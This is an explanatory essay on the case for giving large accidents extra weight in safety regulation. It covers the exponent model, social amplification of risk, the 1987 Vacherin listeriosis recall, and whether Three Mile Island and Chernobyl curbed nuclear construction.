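# Secondary consequences as a reason to give large disasters extra weight

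## What does it mean to give a disaster extra weight?

Road traffic kills people one or two at a time, every day, while a dam failure or an aircraft crash can kill hundreds at once and may not happen again for years. Governments that regulate such hazards have to compare them, since money they spend on one is not available for the other, and they usually start by counting deaths. The count leaves open how much one accident that kills N people should weigh against N accidents that kill one person each, a question the psychologists Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984) took up in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*.

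To give a disaster *extra weight* is to count one accident that kills N people as worse than N accidents that kill one person each. This is a common view. The number of deaths is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from something else, possibly the aftermath.

*Direct consequences* are the deaths, injuries and damage that the accident itself causes. *Secondary consequences*, or ripple effects, are the harms and benefits that result from how people, firms and governments respond to it. If a reactor fails, radiation sickness among the neighbours is a direct consequence. If the government then closes other reactors and utilities burn coal instead, the deaths from coal smoke are a secondary consequence. If the accident also leads to better inspections, the lives they save are a secondary benefit.

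Keeney (1980), a decision analyst, had already made a similar distinction in *Evaluating Alternatives Involving Potential Fatalities*. He split the consequences of fatalities into a personal direct impact and a societal indirect impact, modeled preferences for each separately, and then combined the two models. Roughly, the personal impact falls on the people who die and those close to them, and the societal impact falls on everyone else. The distinction is useful because the two impacts may not grow at the same rate. Twice as many deaths plausibly means twice as much personal loss, but public upheaval might double, increase tenfold or not increase at all, depending on how societies behave.

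### Same expected deaths, different patterns

Regulators mostly deal with accidents that may never happen, so they need a measure that accounts for probability. *Expected deaths* are the average toll, calculated by multiplying each possible number of deaths by its probability and adding up the results. Linnerooth-Buyer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, describes three risks, each involving 1,000 people over one year, that have the same expected deaths but very different patterns.

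In Risk A, each of 1,000 people has a separate 1-in-1,000 chance of dying, as people with high cholesterol might. In Risk B, there is a one-in-ten chance of an event that endangers the whole group, such as a chemical release, and if it happens, each person has a 1-in-100 chance of dying. In Risk C, there is a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster that kills all 1,000 people, and otherwise nobody dies. In all three cases, the expected number of deaths is one, and each person's chance of dying this year is 1 in 1,000.

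An economist who values safety by what the people at risk would pay for it will therefore rate A, B and C as equally bad, as Linnerooth-Buyer shows. This holds only if those people care only about their own odds of survival and their family and friends would pay nothing for their safety. The resulting position, that only expected deaths matter, is called risk neutrality. There is also a moral case for it. Linnerooth-Buyer cites Lichtenstein and colleagues, who argued in 1988 that public decision-makers have an obligation to save as many lives as they can. With a fixed budget, a regulator who spends more per expected death to prevent Risk C than Risk A will on average save fewer people. A blunter objection is that giving disasters extra weight seems to mean valuing people's lives more when they die in large numbers.

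That complaint is a serious objection to the view that a death is worse in itself when others die in the same event, but it doesn't apply to the argument from secondary consequences. Someone who makes that argument can value every life equally and also count further harms, such as lost livelihoods, empty towns and deaths from dirtier substitutes, if those harms actually follow large accidents more than small ones.

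### The exponent model

Most formal proposals for extra weight take one shape. The *exponent model* sets the social cost of an accident with N deaths at

C(N) = N^α

where α (alpha) is a number that the analyst chooses and the unit of cost is an accident with one death. N separate accidents with one death each cost N in total, whatever α may be, because 1 to any power is 1. The single large accident costs N^α. It therefore counts for N^(α−1) times as much as the same deaths spread out. At α = 1 that ratio is 1 and there is no extra weight. Above 1 the ratio climbs with the toll, and below 1 the large accident counts for less than the sum of its deaths.

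An accident that kills 300 people counts as about 940 deaths at α = 1.2, or 3.1 times its actual number. At α = 2 it counts as 90,000, and at α = 3 as 27 million. The same spread appears in Linnerooth-Buyer's three risks. The table gives their expected social cost, assuming that each death in Risk A is a separate accident and that all the deaths in Risk B come from one event. The value 0.8 only illustrates an exponent below 1.

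| | Expected deaths | α = 0.8 | α = 1.2 | α = 2 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Risk B | 1 | 0.63 | 1.6 | 11 | 131 |
| Risk C | 1 | 0.25 | 4.0 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

All three exponents above 1 had serious proponents. The physicist Richard Wilson proposed 2, Ferreira and Slesin proposed 3, and Griesmeyer and Okrent (1981), in *Risk Management and Decision Rules for Light Water Reactors*, proposed 1.2. A regulator who used 3 instead of 1.2 would rate Risk C about 250,000 times worse, a larger difference than most disputes about an accident's probability could produce.

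Keeney argued for a value of α below 1, on grounds of fairness. Suppose that under one policy a particular person is certain to die and a second person is safe, while under an alternative each faces an independent one-in-two chance of death. Expected deaths are one either way, and many people would prefer the alternative because it does not single out a victim. But the alternative has a one-in-four chance of killing both people, along with a one-in-two chance of killing one and a one-in-four chance of killing nobody. Its expected weight in the exponent model is therefore ½ + ¼ × 2^α, compared with exactly 1 for the first policy. The fairer policy is better only if 2^α is less than 2, which requires α to be below 1. So anyone who wants people to share a risk equally has to tolerate a somewhat greater chance of a large toll. However, Keeney's argument concerns who bears the risk of dying and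 does not address the societal impact.

Griesmeyer and Okrent, engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles, argued that the secondary impacts of a large accident reduce society's resilience, which they define as its ability to recover. In *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria*, a report they completed in December 1980, they say that a society can usually plan for large yearly losses that stay fairly constant, and adjust to them. They argue that a sudden catastrophe is different, and that a limit on average deaths per year does not deal with it. They add that exposure to a small dose of radiation may bring trauma that "is real and far exceeds the statistical risk". This reasoning supports some exponent above 1, but it doesn't establish whether 1.2 is a better choice than 1.1 or 1.5.

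The ten quantitative proposals that Griesmeyer and Okrent reviewed did not agree on whether to give a disaster extra weight. Some treated one catastrophe as worse than many smaller accidents with the same total number of deaths, while others limited only the average number of deaths over time. Griesmeyer and Okrent also warned that excessive safety requirements may make one technology so expensive that a country turns to a more harmful alternative.

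### What an exponent of 1.2 implies in money

*Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), a history from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes trial safety goals that the commission's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards proposed in October 1980. The committee applied the same exponent, 1.2, to early deaths and counted delayed cancer deaths without adjustment. It said it wanted to give plant owners an incentive to reduce the catastrophic potential of accidents. It also tentatively capped spending on safety improvements at $1 million for each delayed cancer death averted and $5 million for each "equivalent" early death averted, with early deaths counted after applying the exponent.

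Assigning a dollar value to each equivalent death turns the exponent into a claim that evidence could support or undermine. An accident with 300 early deaths counts as about 940, so the excess is 640 equivalent deaths, or $3.2 billion at $5 million each. If the extra weight represents only secondary consequences, the accident would have to cause that much more secondary harm than 300 separate accidents with one death each. The same calculation gives about $150 million for an accident with 30 deaths and about $59 billion for one with 3,000, all in 1980 dollars. Each tenfold rise in deaths would have to bring roughly a twentyfold rise in this additional harm.

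The model gives no weight to an accident that kills no one, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero. This is true even if the accident ruins the reactor, empties the county around it and brings the industry to a standstill, and a larger exponent does not help. In their own report, Griesmeyer and Okrent suggest that safety criteria should perhaps deal with accidents like the one at Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania reactor that failed in 1979 without large radiological consequences outside the plant. Yet the model gives that accident no weight, whether the exponent is 1.2 or 3, because it caused no early deaths.

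Slovic and colleagues went further and rejected any function of N alone. They drew on several empirical studies, including ratings of ten hypothetical accidents, and argued that an accident's impact depends heavily on its signal value, which is how much people learn from it about the chance and severity of further accidents of its kind, so an accident that does little direct harm can have immense consequences. They wanted analysts to drop such models and work out in detail what events an accident is likely to lead to.

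This is a strong objection to the exponent model but a weaker one to giving large disasters extra weight. A regulator could agree that the death toll alone is a poor guide and still find that the aftermath of large accidents generally does disproportionate damage.

### The argument in four premises

Without the exponent, the case for extra weight on grounds of secondary consequences comes down to this:

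1. Accidents have large secondary consequences.
2. These consequences grow faster than the death toll.
3. They are costs that a safety decision should count.
4. The decision does not already count them elsewhere.

Large secondary consequences are not enough to justify giving a large accident extra weight. Let v be the direct harm of one death, and let S(N) be the secondary harm from an accident with N deaths, minus any secondary benefit. One accident with N deaths causes a total harm of vN + S(N), while N accidents with one death each cause vN + N × S(1). The direct harm is the same in both cases, so the large accident is worse only if S(N) exceeds N × S(1).

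Suppose, with invented figures, that every accidental death brings $2 million in secondary costs, however many people die in the same accident. A regulator should then spend more on preventing accidents of every size, but has no reason to favour preventing large ones. Or suppose that each fatal accident leads to the same $50 million inquiry, whether it kills one person or 300. Then 300 accidents that kill one person each lead to $15 billion in inquiries, while a single accident that kills 300 leads to $50 million, so the small accidents deserve the extra weight.

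Something like a threshold would favour giving large accidents extra weight. Single deaths draw little public response, but an accident above some size leads to a plant closure or a collapse in demand. This is plausible for many industries, but it does not fit the exponent model, in which the extra weight per death always rises with the toll when α is above 1. If an accident with 50 deaths leads to a $10 billion shutdown, and one with 5,000 deaths leads to no further response, the secondary cost per death falls from $200 million to $2 million as the toll rises.

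A regulator may doubt that secondary consequences belong in the decision, even when they are real and severe. Some of them come from fear that the evidence does not support, and better information might be a more sensible remedy than stricter safety rules. Economists disagree about this. In Linnerooth-Buyer's account, Zeckhauser and Viscusi think that people who do not maximise their odds of survival show the limits of human rationality, and Freeman and Portney reply that the public reasonably cares about more than the statistical size of a risk.

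Extra weight can also lead to double counting, as the trial goals of 1980 illustrate. According to the same NRC history, the committee wanted the cost-effectiveness test to include economic losses from damage to property and resources. The committee also proposed allowing spending of up to twice the expected reduction in those losses, partly because some impacts cannot be measured. If the exponent of 1.2 is also meant to cover unmeasured impacts, some of the same harm may be counted twice. An analyst who has already counted the closures, the lost output and the deaths from substitute fuels separately has no reason to raise α above 1 to account for them.

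## How does an accident cause harm beyond its victims?

The secondary harm in that comparison, S(N), comes from the decisions of many people. Shoppers avoid a product or a ministry closes a plant, which affects people who were nowhere near the accident. The most widely used account of how this happens is the social amplification of risk framework, which Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) set out in *The Social Amplification of Risk*. They wanted to explain why events that experts rate as minor sometimes have severe social and economic effects, while hazards they rate as serious hardly worry anyone.

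In *social amplification*, communication and social response make the effects of a risk event larger than its direct harm would suggest. In the opposite process, *social attenuation*, a serious risk draws little response.

### From signals to ripples

The framework uses a model from communications theory, in which a source sends out signals and a transmitter strengthens some, weakens or drops others, and sends a new message to the next transmitter. The source is an event such as an accident, a leak or the discovery of a polluted site, and the signals are pieces of information about it. Kasperson and colleagues call the transmitters amplification stations. These stations include the scientists who assess a risk, the agencies that manage it, the news media, activist groups, opinion leaders, and networks of friends and co-workers. Anyone who hears the news and reacts to it is also a station.

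People notice only a fraction of the signals that reach them. They interpret those signals, often using mental shortcuts, and judge them by their own values. They discuss the signals with people they know, decide whether to tolerate the risk or do something about it, and act on that decision.

Experts can be the first to filter information about a risk. In 1984 the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency was examining ethylene dibromide, a fumigant for soil and grain. The agency concentrated on exposure through food and groundwater because the public was worried about chemicals in both, although it knew that leaded petrol was also a significant source of exposure. As a result, journalists and politicians heard from the start about cancer risks from food and water, but not about the risk from the air.

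Responses to an accident can have secondary consequences, such as lost sales, lower house prices, stricter regulation and higher insurance costs. People notice and react to these consequences too, which can cause third-order impacts on parties with no connection to the original event. Kasperson and colleagues compare the process to ripples in a pond. The effects reach the victims first, then the company or agency responsible, then the rest of the industry and, in extreme cases, other technologies.

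*The social amplification of risk framework*, a review by Kasperson, Webler and colleagues (2022), describes a possible example from Britain. Cox and colleagues analysed workshops in which members of the public discussed ways to remove carbon dioxide from the atmosphere. Participants often cited fracking, which officials had told them was safe, as a reason to doubt similar assurances about carbon removal. Workshops like these can show how people reason from one technology to another, but not how many people do so or what losses result.

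People's response to a risk can also change the physical danger. After the accident at Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted reactors more often for safety checks, although Kasperson and colleagues describe shutdown and restart as by far the riskiest phases of operation. Vaccination is a clearer case. As Larson and colleagues explain in the 2022 special issue, false beliefs about side effects lead some people to refuse a vaccine, which makes them and the people around them more likely to fall ill.

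### Why some events travel further

In the 1988 framework, how far the effects of a risk event spread depends partly on the volume of information about it, how much people dispute that information, how dramatic it is, and its symbolic connotations.

Heavy media coverage can amplify a risk even if it is accurate, because repeated stories keep people's attention on one hazard and remind them of earlier failures. Balanced coverage may not help much, since it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them, as the physicist Alvin Weinberg observed in a remark cited by Kasperson and colleagues. Disputes between experts tend to make the public doubt that anyone understands the hazard, and they damage the credibility of official spokespeople. Dramatic reports, like the headlines that announced thousands of deaths after Chernobyl, make an accident easier to remember and to imagine happening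 again. Wording also affects how people respond to a hazard. Most people would rather live near a "waste disposal facility" than a "dump", even if both terms describe the same place.

These were hypotheses, and according to the 2022 review, nobody had considered the four attributes in any depth until Ram and Webler used them to study two offshore wind projects on the U.S. Atlantic coast. Ram and Webler describe how the parties tried to influence public opinion and point out that people can amplify a technology's benefits as well as its risks.

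*Bad News Has Wings* (Jagiello and Hills, 2018) provides experimental evidence that bad news becomes more negative as people pass it on. Participants received balanced information on a topic that inspires either high or low dread, and each passed a message to the next along a chain. The messages shifted most on the high-dread topic, and showing people the original information again did not correct the bias.

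Four response pathways shape what people do with the information: heuristics and values, social group relationships, signal value, and stigma. Heuristics are mental shortcuts. People need them because they cannot study every risk they face, but the shortcuts sometimes mislead them. Social groups matter because a risk can become a political cause. The two sides then recruit supporters and escalate their rhetoric, and people interpret later news to fit the side they have taken.

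Signal value, or what people infer from an accident about future ones, bears most directly on whether large disasters deserve extra weight. Kasperson and colleagues contrast a train wreck that kills many people with a small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetic engineering laboratory. Trains are familiar, so the wreck may cause little disturbance beyond the victims' families and friends. The small accident may alarm the whole country if people take it to mean that nobody understands the technology or can control it. An event without victims can also cause alarm. If a regulator resigns on grounds of conscience, for example, people may conclude that managers are hiding a danger. Kasperson (2012) later wrote in *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation* that events have a high potential for such effects if people dread them, understand them poorly, or both.

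Some of this is sound reasoning. Suppose, with invented figures, that a regulator is 90% confident that a new type of plant has one serious accident per 10,000 years of operation, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the rate is one per 1,000. If a plant then has an accident in its first year, Bayes' rule raises that 10% to about 53%, and the expected accident rate triples. One more train wreck would hardly change the estimate for trains, because it would add little to their long accident record.

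The number of deaths matters in this calculation only if it shows that accidents of this kind can be worse than people thought. A regulator who wants to give accidents extra weight for their signal value would therefore need to know how surprising they are.

*Stigma* is the avoidance of a place, product, firm or technology because people associate it with danger. Sociologists had used the word for people whom others shun. Kasperson and colleagues applied it to places such as Love Canal, the New York neighbourhood beside a chemical dump, and the Nevada Test Site. They thought it reasonable to assume that such avoidance may have significant social and policy consequences, but called for research into how strong it is and how long it lasts.

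### The Vacherin recall

One small example in the 1988 paper involves Vacherin Mont d'Or, a soft cheese made and eaten in winter in western Switzerland. Producers across the French border make a similar cheese. In the winter of 1983–84, an unusual number of people in western Switzerland fell ill with listeriosis, a bacterial infection that can cause meningitis and is particularly dangerous in pregnancy. *An Epidemic of Food-Borne Listeriosis in Western Switzerland* (Büla, Bille and Glauser, 1995) reports that doctors suspected a common source, but a preliminary study failed to find it. The illness returned each winter. In 1987, another study finally linked it to the cheese, with an odds ratio of 8, meaning that the odds of having eaten Vacherin were eight times as high among patients as in the comparison group.

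By the end of that year there had been 122 cases. Of the 57 patients who were non-pregnant adults, 18 died. Food Safety News' *A dozen cases and two dead in listeria outbreak* (2018) reports 33 deaths in total and calls the outbreak the largest of listeriosis on record in Switzerland. Most of these deaths caused no public alarm at the time. According to The Independent, seven people died in early 1987, and another 24 deaths in the region came to light only afterwards. People became alarmed when investigators identified the cheese as the source, up to four years after the first deaths.

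Switzerland then recalled 200 tons of Vacherin and ordered it burned, and government agencies abroad passed on the warning. In Britain, Edwina Currie, a junior health minister, told Parliament that probably no more than 30 or 40 kilograms of that season's cheese had reached the country (Hansard, 1987). Her department had still issued a general warning on 25 November because it was unsure how much shops had sold.

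French producers were at first pleased by their Swiss rivals' trouble. Then buyers began to avoid Vacherin no matter who had made it, and worldwide consumption fell by over 25%. In Switzerland, 12 cheese-makers had to close, according to Swissinfo's *Listeria outbreak under control*. Two years later, the Los Angeles Times (1989) wrote in a report on a different food scare that people in France still remembered the Vacherin affair with horror.

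The 25% figure comes from a newspaper article of 1 January 1988, only weeks after the recall, so it cannot show how long the slump lasted. People who stopped buying French Vacherin may also not have been overreacting. France introduced its first listeria controls in 1986 for plants that exported cheese to the United States, and extended them to all cheese plants only in 1988. A shopper in December 1987 had no easy way to tell whether a French cheese of the same type was safe. Kasperson and colleagues mention the contamination but not the deaths, which makes the reaction look more excessive than it was.

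The aftermath probably saved lives as well. The Swiss outbreak led France to extend its controls to all cheese plants, and *Effect of prevention measures on incidence of human listeriosis, France, 1987-1997* estimates that French listeriosis fell by 68% over that decade. Contamination of food in shops also fell substantially, and the timing suggests that the industry's preventive measures caused much of the improvement. Some of it came from later steps, such as new controls on ready-to-eat meat in 1992. Still, any calculation of S(N) for the Vacherin outbreak has to subtract the illnesses it prevented from the cheese-makers' losses, and the result could well be negative.

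A scare about one brand does not always spread to other brands of the same product. When French consumers turned away from one brand of Camembert over listeria, other brands did not suffer, and consumption later returned to its original level.

### Why trust is easier to lose than to gain

Reassurance works only if people trust whoever offers it. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic (1993) argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create, which he called the asymmetry principle. He reported a study in which 103 college students considered 45 hypothetical news items about the management of a large nuclear plant in their community. The items included good news, such as the plant reporting no safety problems in the past year, and bad news, such as officials covering up a potential problem. The students said whether each item would raise or lower their trust, and rated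 how strongly on a scale from 1 to 7.

Bad news received far more ratings of 7 than good news did. The only good news that had much effect was that a board of local citizens and environmentalists would monitor the plant and have legal authority to shut it down.

Slovic offered several explanations. Bad news usually concerns a definite event, such as an accident or a lie, while good news is often just the absence of one. People also give bad events more weight and find the sources of bad news more credible. Someone who distrusts an organisation tends to avoid it, so they have few chances to learn that it has improved. Slovic saw conflicts over risk as a side effect of participatory democracy, made worse by social and technological changes that destroy trust, rather than as a result of public ignorance or irrationality.

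Imagined reactions to invented news are weak evidence about real accidents, but the asymmetry has also appeared in other surveys, with qualifications. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, found it among 396 people in Britain asked about genetically modified food. They also examined the role of prior beliefs, since people who already dislike a technology may find bad news about it more convincing. Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002), in *New Information and Social Trust*, concluded from two surveys that people's reactions to news depend on their existing trust as well as on whether the news is good or bad. If so, the same accident could do far more secondary damage to an industry that people already distrust.

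Researchers disagree somewhat about how permanent the damage is. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* describes research by Frewer, Miles and Marsh on a surge of press coverage about genetically modified food. People's sense of the risk rose and fell with the coverage, but their opinion of the benefits stayed low for at least a year. But in *The Social Amplification of Risk Framework: A Normative Perspective on Trust?*, Bearth and Siegrist (2022) reviewed earlier studies of trust and argued that the evidence does not support a "death spiral" in which trust only declines.

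### Serious risks that draw little response

Kasperson and colleagues give indoor radon as an example of attenuation. Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground and can cause lung cancer, yet the public shows little interest in it. Their other examples are smoking, driving without a seat belt, and aflatoxins, which are highly carcinogenic substances sometimes found in peanut butter. All of these hazards were well documented in 1988. Researchers still apply the framework to radon, for instance in *Beyond Communication and Risk in a Post-Pandemic World* (2025), a survey in Spain.

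Some attenuation is necessary, since nobody could get through a day while worrying about every hazard, but it also harms people. In the 2022 special issue, Cantor and colleagues found that the public response to the American opioid crisis was muted before 2011 even as the warning signs increased, which allowed the crisis to grow into a national emergency.

Some serious risks get little public attention, an effect called attenuation, and this complicates the case for giving large disasters extra weight. Radon and opioids, for example, kill people one at a time, with no single event that would make the front page. If public pressure already forces governments to act after large accidents, a regulator might save more lives by spending extra money to prevent the deaths that get less attention.

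### Louder or riskier?

Rayner immediately objected to the framework's amplifier metaphor in *Muddling Through Metaphors to Maturity* (1988), a commentary in the same journal. According to the 2022 review, he and Rip both argued that the framework favours a "correct" expert description of the risk, which society then distorts. Sceptical Scot's *It was like the Titanic* (2019), an essay on the framework, raises the related problem that it is often unclear whether amplification means that the coverage is out of proportion or that the risk itself has grown.

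Kasperson and colleagues anticipated part of this in the original paper, where they wrote that there is no "true" risk separate from a "distorted" one, because public responses help determine how large the risk is. Vaccine refusal supports their view, since talk about a vaccine can lead to more disease. But they also called some events minor and said that the public pays too little attention to radon. Both judgments are hard to make without a standard for how large a risk is, and in practice that standard was the experts' assessment. Busby and Duckett have proposed doing without such a standard and studying how groups that disagree about a risk interpret and respond to one another.

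The objection matters less than it seems to when deciding whether to give large disasters extra weight, because an analyst needs to know whether an accident caused a plant to close or sales to fall, and can find that out without deciding whose view of the risk was correct.

Some critics raise a more serious objection, that nobody can test the framework and that it is useful, at most, for describing cases after the fact. Kasperson and colleagues answered in 2022 that it is a conceptual framework, not a theory, and can be useful without making predictions. They said it helps researchers organise evidence, form testable hypotheses and communicate better about risks. In 1988 they had already written that only time would tell whether a full theory could predict public responses. Some researchers have tried to quantify parts of the framework, notably Renn and colleagues (1992) in a study of 128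 hazard events.

Users of the framework have run into the same limit. Cantor and colleagues found it helpful for organizing the history of the opioid crisis, but they could not use it to judge whether society's response was appropriate, and they thought economic incentives needed separate treatment. In the two cheese scares, the framework can accommodate both the collapse in sales of all Vacherin, as amplification, and the survival of the other Camemberts, but it gives no rule for predicting which outcome would follow each scare.

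The reply is a reasonable defence of a research tool, but it isn't enough for a regulator who wants to give large accidents extra weight, because the regulator has to estimate S(N) before the accident happens. The framework provides a good checklist of what might go into that estimate, but it doesn't provide any numbers.

### Social media

In 1988, Kasperson and colleagues could assume that most people heard about distant accidents from newspapers and broadcasters. Now anyone can pass on a report to a worldwide audience in minutes, and algorithms determine which posts users see. In their 2022 review, Kasperson and colleagues wonder whether amplification is still "social" when software does so much of the selecting.

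Not all of the reviewed studies point towards more alarm. Hopfer and colleagues showed that social media can make a risk seem larger to one audience and smaller to another at the same time. In an experiment by Popovic and colleagues, people under stress reported less concern about a hypothetical risk and played it down in the messages they shared. In a computer model of acute health risks by Comrie and colleagues, misinformation spreads more widely when government health offices stay off social media, which can reduce trust and weaken official control over the risk.

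Greater reach also does not necessarily produce a greater response. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication* (2021), a report for the European Food Safety Authority, cites Wardman and Löfstedt's argument that a message can spread more widely online without a corresponding increase in amplification. Much of the research cannot settle this question because it measures media coverage and provides little evidence of how that coverage changes people's views of a risk. Kasperson and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have worked hard to find out what content spreads but still need to explain why it spreads and how it influences decisions.

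## Did Three Mile Island and Chernobyl stop the growth of nuclear power?

Nuclear power is the usual example of an industry that lost far more from the response to its accidents than from the accidents themselves. According to The Guardian's *Has the Chernobyl disaster affected the number of nuclear plants built?* (2016), operators around the world opened 409 reactors in the 32 years before the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 and 194 in the next three decades. These counts don't show what caused the drop. To estimate S(N) from this history, one has to work out how many more reactors utilities would have built without the accidents.

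### A meltdown without deaths

On 28 March 1979, equipment failure and operator error caused the second reactor at Three Mile Island to lose coolant, and part of its core melted. The plant released a small amount of radioactive gas and iodine. Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, cite official figures from the time that give an average dose of 1.7 millirem in the Harrisburg area, less than two days of natural background radiation. The highest dose outside the plant was about 83 millirem, roughly that of two mammograms. Csereklyei (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy*, reports no deaths or illnesses attributable to the accident after thirty years.

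The Three Mile Island accident still terrified many people. Priests in the area gave general absolution, and a protest in New York drew 200,000 people (*Don't let nuclear accidents scare you away from nuclear power*, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2020). American support for nuclear energy fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979. According to Csereklyei, two things may have made the panic worse. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a nuclear accident, had opened two weeks earlier, and the regulator issued an evacuation order based on false radiation readings, then withdrew it.

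President Carter, who had worked on naval reactors, reportedly told his staff that the accident was minor. According to Poberejsky and Gex, he kept this view from the public because he worried about the anti-nuclear wing of his party. He had been calling for faster licensing of nuclear plants in March, but by April he was describing nuclear power as a last resort.

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then tightened its supervision. *Three Mile Island and Chernobyl*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, lists more inspections, at least two resident inspectors for each plant, and extra equipment for monitoring and controlling accidents. The industry also set up its own body to evaluate plants.

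New rules are most expensive when they take effect during construction. The builder has to redo finished work and keep paying interest on what it has spent until the plant opens. If a utility has already spent $1 billion, a two-year delay adds about $100 million at 5% interest and about $320 million at 15%. Interest rates in the West rose steeply during the 1970s, so a delay that a utility could have absorbed in 1965 might ruin a project in 1980. The accident and the economy each made the other more damaging, so it is hard to divide the blame between them.

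Slovic and colleagues list stricter regulation, reduced operation of reactors and higher construction costs among the consequences of the Three Mile Island accident, and quote an industry estimate of up to $500 billion in extra fuel costs. By a rough calculation, reaching $500 billion would take the loss of 100 reactors for more than 30 years. A one-gigawatt reactor running at 60% of capacity, about the American average at the time, produces 5.3 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If replacing each kilowatt-hour costs three cents more in fuel, which is an invented figure, losing the reactor costs about $160 million a year. American utilities cancelled nearly 100 reactor orders after the accident, according to a count that Csereklyei cites, so on these assumptions the estimate is right only if the accident caused practically all of those cancellations.

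### The 72% and 90% figures

People who discuss these accidents often claim that Three Mile Island led to a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide and that Chernobyl made countries over 90% less likely to build nuclear plants. Just Security's *The United States Must Avoid AI’s Chernobyl Moment*, which warns of a similar backlash against AI, repeats both figures and attributes the first only to "statistical analysis".

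The source is probably the work of the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann. In *Nuclear Inertia* (2011), an article for Slate, he describes spending two years on a database of every nuclear power plant built worldwide between 1965 and 2000 and nearly 75 accidents, most of them much less famous than Three Mile Island. He then used data on 129 countries to test several explanations for why countries build reactors. In *Splitting Atoms* (2012), he reports that major accidents substantially reduce the probability of construction, especially in democracies and in countries that have not invested in nuclear energy before.

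Fuhrmann used a logit model, a standard method for outcomes that either happen or don't. Here the outcome is whether a country builds a reactor in a given period. If p is the probability that it does, a simplified version of the model is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × (after Three Mile Island) + b₂ × (after Chernobyl) + other factors

Each accident variable is 0 before the accident and 1 afterwards. The other factors include a country's economic development and how much of its energy it has to import. The computer finds the values of b that best fit the historical record. A negative b₁ means that construction became less likely after Three Mile Island, with the other factors held constant. A 72% fall in probability would reduce a country's 5% chance of building to 1.4%.

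The statistics measured whether a country started building reactors, rather than how many were built worldwide. A country counts as a "yes" whether it starts one reactor or ten, so Just Security's phrase about a decline in global construction may overstate what the statistics measured.

A more serious problem is that the accident variable also captures the effects of any other change after 1979 that the model does not include separately. The explanatory variables listed in Csereklyei's summary of the study do not include interest rates, construction costs or the growth of electricity demand.

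Csereklyei's own study found, by contrast, that Three Mile Island had no significant worldwide effect on construction starts. She used data from 31 countries between 1965 and 2009 and measured generating capacity instead of using a yes-or-no measure. She found that Chernobyl reduced construction starts worldwide, though the effect wore off in some regions after ten to thirty years.

The studies may disagree partly because they cover different countries. Fuhrmann's sample includes many countries that never had a reactor, and he found that accidents deterred newcomers most. Three Mile Island could have discouraged such countries while having little effect on those that already had large programmes. Csereklyei also expects an accident to have a lasting effect in the country where it happens, so her result does not rule out such an effect from Three Mile Island in the United States.

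### An industry already in trouble

American utilities were canceling reactors well before the Three Mile Island accident. Hultman and Koomey (2013), in *Three Mile Island*, found that 40% of all U.S. reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before it. They accept that safety concerns drove public opposition to new reactors, but argue that the industry already faced substantial economic and competitive obstacles. Koomey (2013) also answered "no" in a blog post titled *Was Three Mile Island the main driver of US nuclear power's decline?*

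The nuclear industry also had problems besides accidents. Demand for large power stations grew by 6–7% a year in the 1960s but weakened after the oil crisis of 1973–74, leaving utilities with more capacity than they needed. Some plants cost ten times their original budget. Construction starts worldwide fell sharply from 1977. Regulation was also getting tougher long before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. *Uranium Triangle* (2022), a study of American licensing records, dates the increase in regulatory and political scrutiny to about 1970 and finds longer delays where state governments took part in licensing.

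Poberejsky and Gex reply that utilities cancelled even more reactors between 1979 and 1984. Before the accident, utilities had cancelled only three reactors that were already under construction, but from 1980 to 1984 they cancelled 32. A utility loses far more by abandoning a half-built reactor than by abandoning a plan, so conditions had clearly become much worse.

But it isn't clear that Three Mile Island was responsible. Utilities had begun many reactors during the boom of the early 1970s, so by 1980 they had more half-built plants to abandon. The Washington Public Power Supply System tried to build five reactors on three sites with three different designs, and the project ended in what Poberejsky and Gex call the second-largest municipal bond default in American history. The agency suspended work on one reactor after spending $2.1 billion and completing 60% of the plant. With high interest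 rates and weak demand, the project could have failed even without the accident.

Economic explanations also have a weakness, since Csereklyei found no significant effect of real interest rates, inflation or national income on reactor construction. However, her data cover many countries where the state built or financed reactors, and expensive borrowing may have mattered less there than in the United States, where utilities had to raise the money themselves.

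Hultman and Koomey's 40% figure is good evidence that one accident did not destroy a healthy industry. It doesn't show how many of the remaining 60% would have happened anyway. Without the accident, the industry might have recovered after a few bad years, as industries often do, or it might still have declined, only more slowly.

### What a fair comparison would need

A fair estimate has to compare what happened with the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the accident. Extending the earlier trend is the easiest method, but it greatly overestimates how many American reactors would have been built, because the trend includes a boom that had ended before the accident. In the late 1960s, the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission expected the country to have 1,000 reactors by 2000, and nobody blames Three Mile Island for the whole shortfall.

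A better comparison would begin with utilities' remaining orders and construction plans in early 1979. It would allow for demand, interest rates, the price of coal and regulations already being developed. Ideally, it would follow individual projects, so that a researcher could compare two similar half-built reactors, one whose owner decided its future before the accident and one whose owner decided afterwards. Cooper, in *Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Economics*, assembled data of roughly this kind on 251 planned American reactors, with two dozen variables that might affect the decision to build or cancel.

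Poberejsky and Gex instead used a synthetic control, a weighted combination of data from several other countries that matches American reactor construction before 1979. They used the later data from those countries to estimate what would have happened in the United States without the accident. They conclude that the country could have had 200 more reactors today.

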